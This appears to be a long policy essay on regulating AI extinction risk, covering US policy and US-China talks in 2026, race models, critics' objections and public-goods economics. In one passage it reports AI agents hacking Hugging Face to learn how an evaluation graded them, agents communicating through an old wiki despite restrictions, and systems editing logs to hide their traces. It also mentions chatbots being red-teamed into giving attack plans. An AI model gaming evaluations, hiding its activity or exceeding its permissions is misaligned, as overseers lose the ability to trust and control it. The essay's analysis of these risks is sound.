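Courts are much less useful against extinction, because they mostly act after the harm, when nobody would be left to sue. The threat of a lawsuit also deters a company only up to the amount it can pay, which the economist Steven Shavell called the "judgment proof problem" in 1986. A company worth $1 trillion can lose at most $1 trillion, whether it destroys a city or kills everyone. To prevent such a disaster, a national government would have to impose conditions before a developer trains or releases a model. It could do so, and Aguirre's proposals for licences and market bans show how strict purely national regulation might be. In Washington in 2026, however, most people who wanted national control also wanted light regulation.

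### The cost of caution

Rules that prevent a disaster can also prevent or delay benefits, and these losses are hard to see. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that stricter American drug laws passed in 1962 had cut the number of new medicines by more than half. Patients who died for lack of a drug that was never developed did not know that it could have existed.

The possible losses from delaying AI are large. About 60 million people die each year. If AI produced treatments that prevented a tenth of those deaths, about six million more people would die if it were delayed by a year. In "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence" (2026), Bostrom compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. He found that if only the interests of people now alive count, even a high probability of catastrophe can be worth accepting, since those people will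 all die eventually without some great advance in medicine. His earlier case for caution gave enormous weight to future generations, so the two papers differ mostly in whose interests they count.

Delay could also weaken security. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

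How much these arguments prove depends on the proposed rule. Testing that delays each release by three weeks holds back very little medical progress, but a 20-year ban could hold back a great deal. The argument about lost progress is therefore much stronger against the campaigners for a ban than against the leaders who asked for mandatory testing.

### The American position in 2026

On 22 September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any globalist scheme to control AI, and that he would not stifle something "bigger than the industrial revolution". He said that whoever mastered the technology first would win. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the Security Council a year earlier that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI.

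Trump also compared warnings about AI to warnings about the climate, saying that AI's critics were the same people who had predicted that everyone would be dead in 12 years from global warming (Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*). The "12 years" seems to come from a 2018 report by the UN's climate panel, which found that emissions would have to fall by almost half by 2030 to keep warming to 1.5°C. The panel did not predict that everyone would die. Even if it had, one group's failed climate forecast would be weak evidence about AI, particularly since many of the people now warning about AI build it for a living. The comparison does contain the reasonable point that governments should be wary of imposing large costs because of frightening predictions. Trump himself said in the same speech that "we have to be careful" with AI.

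A week later, on 29 September, Trump presented his alternative, a voluntary accord he signed with Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) lists its four layers as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. An outside auditor would assess whether a company's controls work, and a committee of its board would read the auditors' reports. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the companies also promised to try to stop their AI tools from hacking into systems "in unintended ways", a direct response to the summer's incidents.

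Trump called the accord "morally binding" and thought self-interest would enforce it. "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake," he told reporters (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). This fairly describes the incentives around an ordinary product failure, which drives away the company's customers. It is less convincing for extinction, because most of the loss would fall on people outside the company.

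Another weakness of the audits is that they measure a company against its own controls and intentions, so a company with weak controls that work as planned could pass. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, noted that the companies already followed some of the accord's steps or had promised to. But according to the accord, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, and Trump said he might appoint a committee of about ten people to oversee the companies. If Congress did codify the steps, the United States would have binding national rules that it had already tried out.

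Supporters of national control say national governments answer to voters. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from 17 to 20 September, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. On the morning of the accord, Trump promised not to limit that development. Elections are decided on many issues, so a government can ignore majority opinion on one of them for years, but a world regulator would be even less accountable to voters.

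### Talks with China

The Trump administration has meanwhile tried dealing with China directly. An agreement between the two countries would cover most of the world's frontier AI, and two governments can bargain more easily than 190. The two governments had already held talks on AI, though only one round, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

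Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the new dialogue's first session during trade talks in New York and Washington on 20–23 September 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果* (2026). After Xi's state visit that week, the two governments announced they would hold another session by the end of November and set up a channel to alert each other to AI incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's name for AI in general, while the Chinese announcement kept the word "AI". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements.

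The announcement left most of the work undone. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, reported in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the negotiators had been short of time and had left specific problems for November. It sensibly listed what the two sides needed to agree on, including what counts as a major risk, how quickly to report an incident, what information to share, and what should happen if one of them fails to report.

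Trump then seemed to lose interest. On 29 September, the day of the accord, he described the race with China as having a winner, a loser and no "second place". "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading," he said of cooperation with China. His Treasury Secretary, Bessent, was more ambitious. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

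Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. This goes further than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons, and is directly relevant to the danger that a crisis between armed forces could escape human control. But "involved" could mean that an officer chooses each target, or that a president approves a whole campaign and machines carry it out. Udinmwen (2026) reported on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

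It is also unclear whether the promised second session took place. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still said it was scheduled for that month, and neither government appears to have announced a session since. By early December, the publicly known results were one session, an agreement to create a channel, and a spoken understanding about military AI. The two countries had not announced a common definition of a serious incident or a shared test. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

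### When a lead buys caution

The most important argument for national control is that a careful leader makes everyone safer. A country that is well ahead can spend time on safety without losing the race. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple model of this idea in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013).

Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Every team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity, ranging from 0 if it doesn't mind who wins to 1 if it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

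If the teams know one another's capabilities, the most safety the leader can afford is:

$$s = \min\left(1, \frac{\Delta}{e}\right)$$

Here Δ is the leader's capability advantage over the second team. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would gain by taking fewer precautions and overtaking it. With an advantage of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% risk of disaster. Doubling the advantage removes the risk, while doubling the enmity instead raises it to 70%.

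| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Safety (*s*) | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 70% |

The model therefore supports the claim that a lead can allow more caution, and gives a reason to restrict exports of advanced chips to rivals. It also suggests that leaders should avoid talking as though coming second would be a catastrophe, because a race with "no second place" has an enmity close to 1.

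In the model, a developer's caution depends on its lead over its nearest competitor. If the two most advanced developers are both American, the country's lead over China doesn't make either of them careful, because each is worried about the other. Five of the six companies in the September accord compete to build frontier models. Companies sometimes slow down voluntarily, as OpenAI did when it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the accord. But if a government wants to use a national lead to develop AI more carefully, it has to restrain all its leading companies at once. The argument for a careful leader is therefore an argument for binding national rules, which Trump has so far declined to impose.

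Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that teams take more risk, on average, when they know more about one another's capabilities. A team that learns its rival is close behind has a reason to hurry. This complicates the internationalist case for more disclosure by developers, and the hope that exchanges between Washington and Beijing will calm the race.

### When safety methods backfire

A careful leader could also develop better safety methods and give them to its rivals. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, is a formal study of races between states for dangerous technologies. It found that better safety methods can lead rivals to run more risk, just as a driver with better brakes may drive faster.

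A small change to the earlier model shows how this could leave everyone worse off. In that model, a team that takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster if it wins. Suppose both teams adopt a method that gives even a careless team a 20% chance of avoiding one. Carelessness is now less risky for the team in second place, so with an advantage of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader has to reduce its precautions from 0.6 to 0.35 to stay ahead. The risk of disaster rises from 40% to 52%. The method would make the world safer only if it removed more than about 43% of the danger of carelessness.

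The result is different if the new method makes precautions less time-consuming. If each unit of safety slowed the teams down by 20% less, the leader could adopt a safety level of 0.75, and the risk would fall to 25%. A leader should therefore prefer sharing methods that reduce the delay from precautions to sharing methods that make rushing less dangerous. Real methods may do both. For example, a tool that finds flaws in a model during training saves a careful developer time and also makes a reckless developer's model less likely to fail.

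### A rival's accident

Both versions of the model end when one team wins, so nobody else can cause a disaster afterwards. Internationalists think this leaves out the main problem, which is that a national lead does not protect the leader from a rival's accident. The rival may build the same dangerous system a year later with fewer precautions.

Suppose three countries each build such a system, and each system has an independent 10% chance of killing everyone. The total risk is about 27%. If the leading country cuts its own system's risk to 1%, everyone is safer, but the total falls only to about 20% because the other two systems are as dangerous as before.

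Supporters of national control can answer that a leader can also reduce its rivals' risk by slowing them down. The Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips again in November, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. But this may not work for long. Bessent noted that Chinese buyers had ordered few of the Nvidia chips they could still get, because China is trying to build its own, although he thought China was probably many years behind. Restrictions may also increase enmity, which in the model makes the leader less careful.

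A leading country might instead use its own advanced AI to detect and contain dangerous systems elsewhere. This could work if the first such AI were safe and powerful enough, and the race would then end with the first winner. But the country would have to solve the safety problem while it was still ahead, and then take on something like the worldwide policing role that critics of a world regulator fear.

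The most practical answer is that the leading country can bargain from strength, offering chips, market access or safety methods in exchange for limits it can verify. The incident channel is a small step in this direction, and it makes sense only if each government thinks the other's accidents could hurt it. But Trump treated America's lead as a reason not to bargain, and a country that never bargains with its lead does not make its rivals safer. If Washington did make such a deal with Beijing, the two governments would be regulating AI jointly, and the remaining disagreement with internationalists would mostly be about whether the other 190 or so countries should have a say.

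## The case against putting extinction first

Internationalists and supporters of national control mostly argue about who should regulate AI. Other critics object to making extinction the reason for regulating it. Some think nobody can estimate the risk. Others think talk of extinction distracts governments from people AI already harms, or that it gives power to the companies and countries that would write the rules. Many of these critics still want strict regulation.

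The critics also disagree with one another. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who doubt the estimates, call AI a "normal technology". Audrey Watters, a critic of AI in education, argued against that phrase in a November talk, published as *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026).

### Numbers without a basis

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should ignore forecasts of extinction from AI. A forecaster can normally justify a probability by counting similar past events, calculating from a tested theory, or pointing to a record of accurate forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these works for extinction from AI.

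An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. Extinction caused by AI has no reference class. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows how likely anyone is to build superintelligence or lose control of it. Theory can sometimes make up for missing cases. Scientists can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid strike because they have observed thousands of small impacts and the same physics governs large ones. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and the people who build and govern it will behave.

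That leaves judgement, and judgements differ enormously. In one tournament in 2022, the higher estimates from AI experts were at least 100 times the lower ones from trained forecasters. Past scores can't easily settle whom to believe. Imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives an answer below 1%. That forecaster would overestimate a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousand-fold. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate how many forecasts it would take to tell from their scores who was better, if each answered a different set of questions. Under the logarithmic rule, a common way of scoring forecasts, the number is roughly:

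$$N \approx \frac{1}{\varepsilon^4}$$

ε is the lowest probability the cautious forecaster will give. With ε at 0.01, *N* is about 100 million. Under the Brier score, another common scoring rule, *N* is about a trillion.

These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, their identical answers about common events would cancel out, and about 100,000 questions would be enough under the logarithmic rule. Only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a true probability below 1%, and a very patient forecaster could answer that many. The bigger problem is that skill at forecasting a thousand other rare events might not carry over to AI, so the argument about track records depends on the argument about reference classes.

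Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that most estimates of extinction risk are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people who fear it are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns a probability of zero to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to guess high. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a hunch is good enough. They would accept policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and that help even if the risk is negligible.

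The philosopher Huw Price gives the best reply in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. In January 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals fail on the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets. They had no large statistical trials to cite. Managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died. Price suggests using the risk of commercial flying, about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk for AI that could threaten the species. Nobody can show that advanced AI is that safe, whatever the right estimate of its risk may be.

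The objection still partly applies to Price. One worry is that his rule would forbid almost anything for which someone can imagine a terrible enough outcome. He answers that the claimed probabilities for AI are far from tiny, but Narayanan and Kapoor reject those probabilities.

Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on people who want to restrict AI, while Price places it on people who want to set the danger aside. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who compares an emergency room with a criminal court. The emergency room treats many people who aren't having a heart attack, because missing a real one is so dangerous, whereas the court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. AI regulation can resemble either. A credible warning is enough to justify mandatory testing, which is like keeping a patient in overnight, but a 20-year ban needs stronger evidence.

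Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restricting AI development was likely to increase existential risk, but their prediction, like predictions of extinction, has no reference class or track record to support it.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight Institute at Columbia University. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool people can control, and they expect its effects to take decades to arrive because companies must first build products and change how they work. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They recommend resilience against catastrophe, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

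The journalist Derek Thompson argued that AI, unlike cars, can develop unpredictable new abilities, and that this could justify extraordinary regulation, including bans on selling dangerous models. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026). They call a measure extraordinary if it acts on harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal democratic process. They argue that the more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification should be.

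Critics also make a practical objection that limits on access to AI could easily fail. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the methods for building AI are widely known, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. A single breakthrough that made training cheaper could undo the limits. When computer worms began to spread, companies responded by fixing flaws faster and paying outsiders to report them, rather than by restricting access to computers. In biology, suppliers could screen orders for synthetic DNA, which would help against an attacker whether or not AI was involved.

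If this approach works, countries have less reason to supply AI safety jointly, because each keeps most of the benefit of its own resilience. Kenya, for example, has a reason to protect its hospitals from hackers even without a treaty. There are exceptions, such as fixing software that everyone uses or giving early warning of an epidemic, but much of AI safety would become a matter for ordinary national policy.

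Resilience is a weak answer to extinction, because nobody would be left to recover, but it might stop a smaller disaster from growing. That is plausible for a pandemic, which takes time to spread, so health authorities have a chance to act. It is harder to see how a society could become resilient to an AI system that outthinks the people defending against it.

Kapoor and Narayanan changed some of their views because of the incidents of 2026. In the worst, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) hacked Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Other agents used an old wiki to communicate with each other despite restrictions. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan admitted that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, had paid too little attention to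 dangers during development and testing, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They now want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and see standards for how developers run themselves as an important way to slow frontier AI development. Their position is now fairly close to that of the leaders who asked for mandatory testing in September, but still far from that of the campaigners for a ban.

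They think a different claim, their "continuity hypothesis", has held up. According to this hypothesis, dangerous behaviour becomes visible well before AI can do serious harm. They note that this year's rogue agents were incompetent at hiding their traces, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because people only hear about the agents that failed to hide. Today's systems can already edit logs to conceal their activities, according to Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*.

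Narayanan has also said what would make his framework fail. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July lecture, he defended it "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Piper points out that OpenAI and Anthropic intend to hand as much of their research as possible to AI within about two years. In November METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research.

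The critic Eryk Salvaggio was suspicious of that estimate in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). He wrote that METR has close ties to the industry, that Anthropic had redacted the most useful evidence, and that the company was about to sell shares to the public. Those are good reasons to want the evidence published, but they don't show that the estimate is wrong. A doubled pace isn't yet the break that Narayanan described, but the leading companies are working toward the one development he said could overturn his view.

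### Do warnings about extinction crowd out present harms?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training their most powerful models for six months. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied within days. Their 2021 paper, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", had compared language models to parrots because the models string together likely words without understanding them.

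In their reply, the four researchers said the letter ignored what companies were already doing: exploiting workers, committing "massive data theft", spreading synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. They wanted laws requiring developers to disclose their training data and make clear when media was synthetic. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna repeated the complaint that summer in a Scientific American essay, using its title to urge readers to focus on real harm over "end-of-humanity hype".

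Such harm has already happened, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on forecasts. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family because facial-recognition software had wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring system that treated foreign nationality as a warning sign, and it wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of benefit fraud. The government resigned over the affair in 2021. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent about $25 million to criminals after a video call with deepfakes of senior colleagues.

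The displacement objection also claims that attention to extinction takes attention away from people like Williams. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Each participant read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten these from real news items in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

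As intended, the headlines about existential risk led people to rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their effect on ratings of immediate harms was much less consistent.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of existential-risk headlines | Adjusted *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
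| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low *p*-value means that chance alone would rarely produce an effect that large, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. Only one result in the table is clearly below 0.05, and it counts against the displacement objection, since headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing immediate harm. The best evidence for the objection is the fall of 0.42 in the second study, but it narrowly missed the threshold and did not recur in the larger third study. Participants in every group of the third study thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

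These experiments can't settle how legislators and funders respond. A survey respondent can rate two dangers highly without giving anything up, but a committee that spends a month on one bill can't spend that month on another, and a foundation can't give away the same dollar twice. The experiments also measured opinions just after people had read five headlines, whereas politicians hear from lobbyists and campaigners for years. Politicians' attention can shift quickly. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) reports that dozens of politicians called for new safety rules after an Anthropic researcher resigned in September over fears about out-of-control AI, but nobody has measured what those politicians would otherwise have worked on.

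Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more American states followed on 14 October. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading" protections for different age groups. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law.

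These cases began in a year when fear of losing control of AI was unusually prominent, so the fear plainly hasn't stopped officials from acting on present harms. But most of the cases concern harm to consumers, particularly children, and prosecuting such harm is popular. They are weaker evidence about facial recognition or biased benefit systems, which governments often use themselves. Prosecutors were also applying existing laws, so the cases don't show whether legislatures have neglected to write new ones.

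A stronger reply to the objection is that many rules help with both kinds of danger. The LessWrong essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* makes this claim in its title. Incident reports and access for outside auditors are useful to regulators investigating fraud and to those looking for signs of losing control of AI. The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas reportedly asked for documents on both safety incidents and privacy policies. Safeguards against misuse can also help with both dangers. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reported that in November, American government investigators posing as attackers got four leading chatbots to produce workable plans for a bombing and an attack on the power grid. Fixing this would reduce an ordinary criminal danger and might make a catastrophic one less likely.

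The overlap is much smaller for discrimination. An auditor who checks whether a hiring tool rejects too many women learns nothing about whether a frontier model could help someone design a virus, and the hiring tool may not even contain a frontier model. A regulator with a fixed staff would have to choose between the two jobs. Priorities therefore matter most for the harms that Stochastic Parrots and allied work emphasize most.

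People who fear extinction may have tactical reasons to talk about other harms first. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. A campaigner who wants strict rules on frontier AI might get them sooner by campaigning first about chatbots that harm teenagers, but only if the resulting law also covered frontier models.

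### Who benefits from strict rules?

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, which economists call regulatory capture. Rules with a fixed cost favour large companies. A $5 million licence would take half the annual revenue of a company that earns $10 million a year, but 0.05% of the revenue of one that earns $10 billion. When Altman asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license powerful models, critics saw a company trying to shut out competitors. Time magazine reported the next month that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act.

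Talk of extinction may help such companies in another way. In June 2023 the editors of Nature wrote that the idea of AI as an all-powerful machine encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulation. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (James O'Sullivan, 2025) describes tech "prophets" who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. Investors don't seem to mind the warnings. Kornbluh noted that Anthropic told them it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify" and still went public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion.

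A warning can be both profitable and true, however. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, which suggests that his warnings were not marketing. The companies' lobbying also fits the capture theory badly. In 2024 California's legislature passed a safety bill that applied mainly to models costing more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. If strict safety rules benefited large developers, these companies should have welcomed the bill. California's narrower law of 2025 places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which shows that legislators can write safety rules without burdening small companies.

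Capture may be more common in the opposite direction, with companies using their influence to weaken rules. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions a stalled bill in London, a slimmed-down AI Act in Brussels and shelved disclosure rules in Washington, and notes that only one side was organised each time. Companies can also influence the standards they are judged by. In September Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators the same kind of continuous access as employees, but the companies would still define the risk thresholds. This kind of capture is a reason to have public standards and independent inspectors, for rules about discrimination as much as for rules about extinction.

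Calling AI regulation a "global" public good may also help the few companies and governments that create the danger escape their share of the blame. But not everyone who benefits from regulation has to share the blame. A town can make a factory pay for its own filters even though everyone there benefits from clean air. Supporters of joint regulation could answer this objection by naming the developers and host governments that have to act first, as Türk's open letter nearly did.

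### Countries without frontier AI

Poorer countries have more specific reasons for suspicion. A uniform limit preserves existing differences, because countries that already have advanced AI can keep using it while others lose the chance to build their own. The economist Ha-Joon Chang made a similar argument about trade in *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002), accusing rich countries of protecting their own industries while they were growing and later telling poor countries not to.

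How much this matters depends on where the limit is. A rule that applied only to the largest training runs would affect a handful of companies, nearly all American or Chinese, and wouldn't stop anything a university in Nairobi does now. The chip limit in MIRI's draft treaty would cover much smaller operators. With equipment that cost roughly half a million dollars new, the university could exceed the limit and have to accept inspectors. Restricting downloadable models could be worse for poor countries, where researchers adapt them to local languages.

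People also disagree about what AI is for. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore contrasts a Western emphasis on privacy and precaution with the greater weight that people in Africa and India tend to give to development and control over their own data. Someone whose nearest doctor is a day's journey away may reasonably accept more risk from a medical chatbot than someone with a doctor nearby.

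But extinction would be at least as bad for poorer countries. The median African is about 19 years old and the median European is over 40, so the average African has more years of life to lose. African governments also have little influence over American laboratories' safety practices without an international agreement. The fairness objection is therefore a better argument for changing the terms of joint regulation than for rejecting it. Rich countries could pay for the inspections, guarantee access to approved models, and share the benefits of any AI that only they are allowed to build. None of the leaders' statements from this autumn contains a binding promise to do any of these things.

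### Who may decide for humanity?

An agreement between governments might still leave ordinary people out. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers issued a statement titled "We Must Act Now". Landemore asked who "we" are, noting that the statement called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders, and mentioned society only as a beneficiary.

Anyone who objects to a few officials deciding for humanity should object at least as much to a few executives doing so, which is what happens without an agreement. A developer that takes a 1% risk of killing everyone has made a decision for eight billion people, and very few of them can vote against it or sue. Companies also make less dramatic choices alone. *Let the Public Govern AI* (Siu, 2025) cites Meta's internal guidelines for its AI as an example of rules that a small group makes in private.

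In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose involving everyone else through a global citizens' assembly, a body of ordinary people chosen to reflect humanity's diversity and independent of AI companies and governments. Their argument depends on seeing the AI race differently, as similar to a stag hunt. In this game, each hunter prefers to help catch a stag but settles for a hare if the others seem likely to desert.

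Suppose a joint slowdown is worth 10 to each developer if all of them keep to it and nothing if any of them defects, while racing is worth 3 whatever the others do. A developer with one rival should slow down if it is more than 30% sure that the rival will. If it has five rivals that decide independently, it should slow down only if its confidence in each of them, *p*, satisfies:

$$p^5 > 0.3$$

In a stag hunt, unlike in free-riding, a developer that trusts the others has no reason to cheat, but it would need to be about 79% sure of each of them. Landemore and Tang therefore want verification and a witness that all sides believe, since a rival has little reason to trust evaluators that a company brought in to apply its own thresholds.

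The comparison to a stag hunt is less convincing for governments. A government isn't in a stag hunt if it thinks winning the AI race is worth more than a shared slowdown, and Trump has often talked as though this were true of the United States. An assembly might persuade some voters that he is wrong, but it couldn't change the payoffs.

The assembly itself has precedents. António Guterres endorsed a global assembly that met alongside the 2021 UN climate summit in Glasgow, according to Democracy Without Borders. Tech Policy Press' *Could a Global Citizens Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* reported that a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly began in September 2024 with support from Brazil, Ireland and Vanuatu. National citizens' assemblies have sometimes had real influence. Ireland's recommended legalising abortion before voters did so in a 2018 referendum. But in France, President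 Macron promised to pass on a climate assembly's proposals "without filter", then rejected or weakened many of them.

Choosing and briefing a representative group from every region takes a long time. In August Landemore proposed a faster start, in which companies would use their own chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI. Online discussions between people would follow, then local and national assemblies, and finally a global one. She conceded that the models might distort the answers, because The Economist compared 25 of them and found that their output often reflects more extreme values than those of the average person in 88 countries. The plan would also rely on the companies to gather the public views that are supposed to restrain them. The September proposal calls for independence from the companies, which is safer but gives up their access to so many people.

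Representation also creates a political problem. In an assembly of 100 people chosen in proportion to population, about 18 would come from India, 17 from China and four from the United States. That is fair to individuals, but it would give almost no influence to the country with the most advanced AI, whose government already rejects global oversight. Members from authoritarian countries might also be afraid to disagree with their governments in public. Landemore expects the resulting principles to have the same kind of authority as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces and many governments violate. Such an assembly could give a willing government a mandate to restrain its own developers, or do some damage to an unwilling government's reputation, but it could not stop a training run.

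## Does AI regulation fit the economics of public goods?

A law or treaty that restrains only some AI developers could still make everyone safer. How much safer depends on what economists call the supply rule, which describes how one developer's caution combines with everyone else's. The rule affects how much free-riding to expect and who has to take part, so it matters at least as much as the label "public good". That label would apply whether it took two governments or 190 to keep extinction risk low, because the benefit would be non-rival and non-excludable in both cases.

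### How contributions combine

The economist Jack Hirshleifer compared three supply rules in 1983, and his short correction to that paper, *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), added a formula for some of the cases in between. Suppose *n* parties contribute the amounts *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>n</sub>, and *X* is the amount of the good that everyone then enjoys. Under the sum rule, every contribution counts equally:

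$$X = x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n$$

Under the weakest-link rule, only the smallest contribution counts, as with the lowest stretch of a sea wall:

$$X = \min(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n)$$

Under the best-shot rule, only the largest counts, as when several laboratories look for the same cure:

$$X = \max(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n)$$

Some goods have a threshold instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives the example of an election, in which a couple of extra votes can turn defeat into victory. If *T* is the total required and *B* is the whole benefit:

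$$X = \begin{cases} B & \text{if } x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n \geq T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

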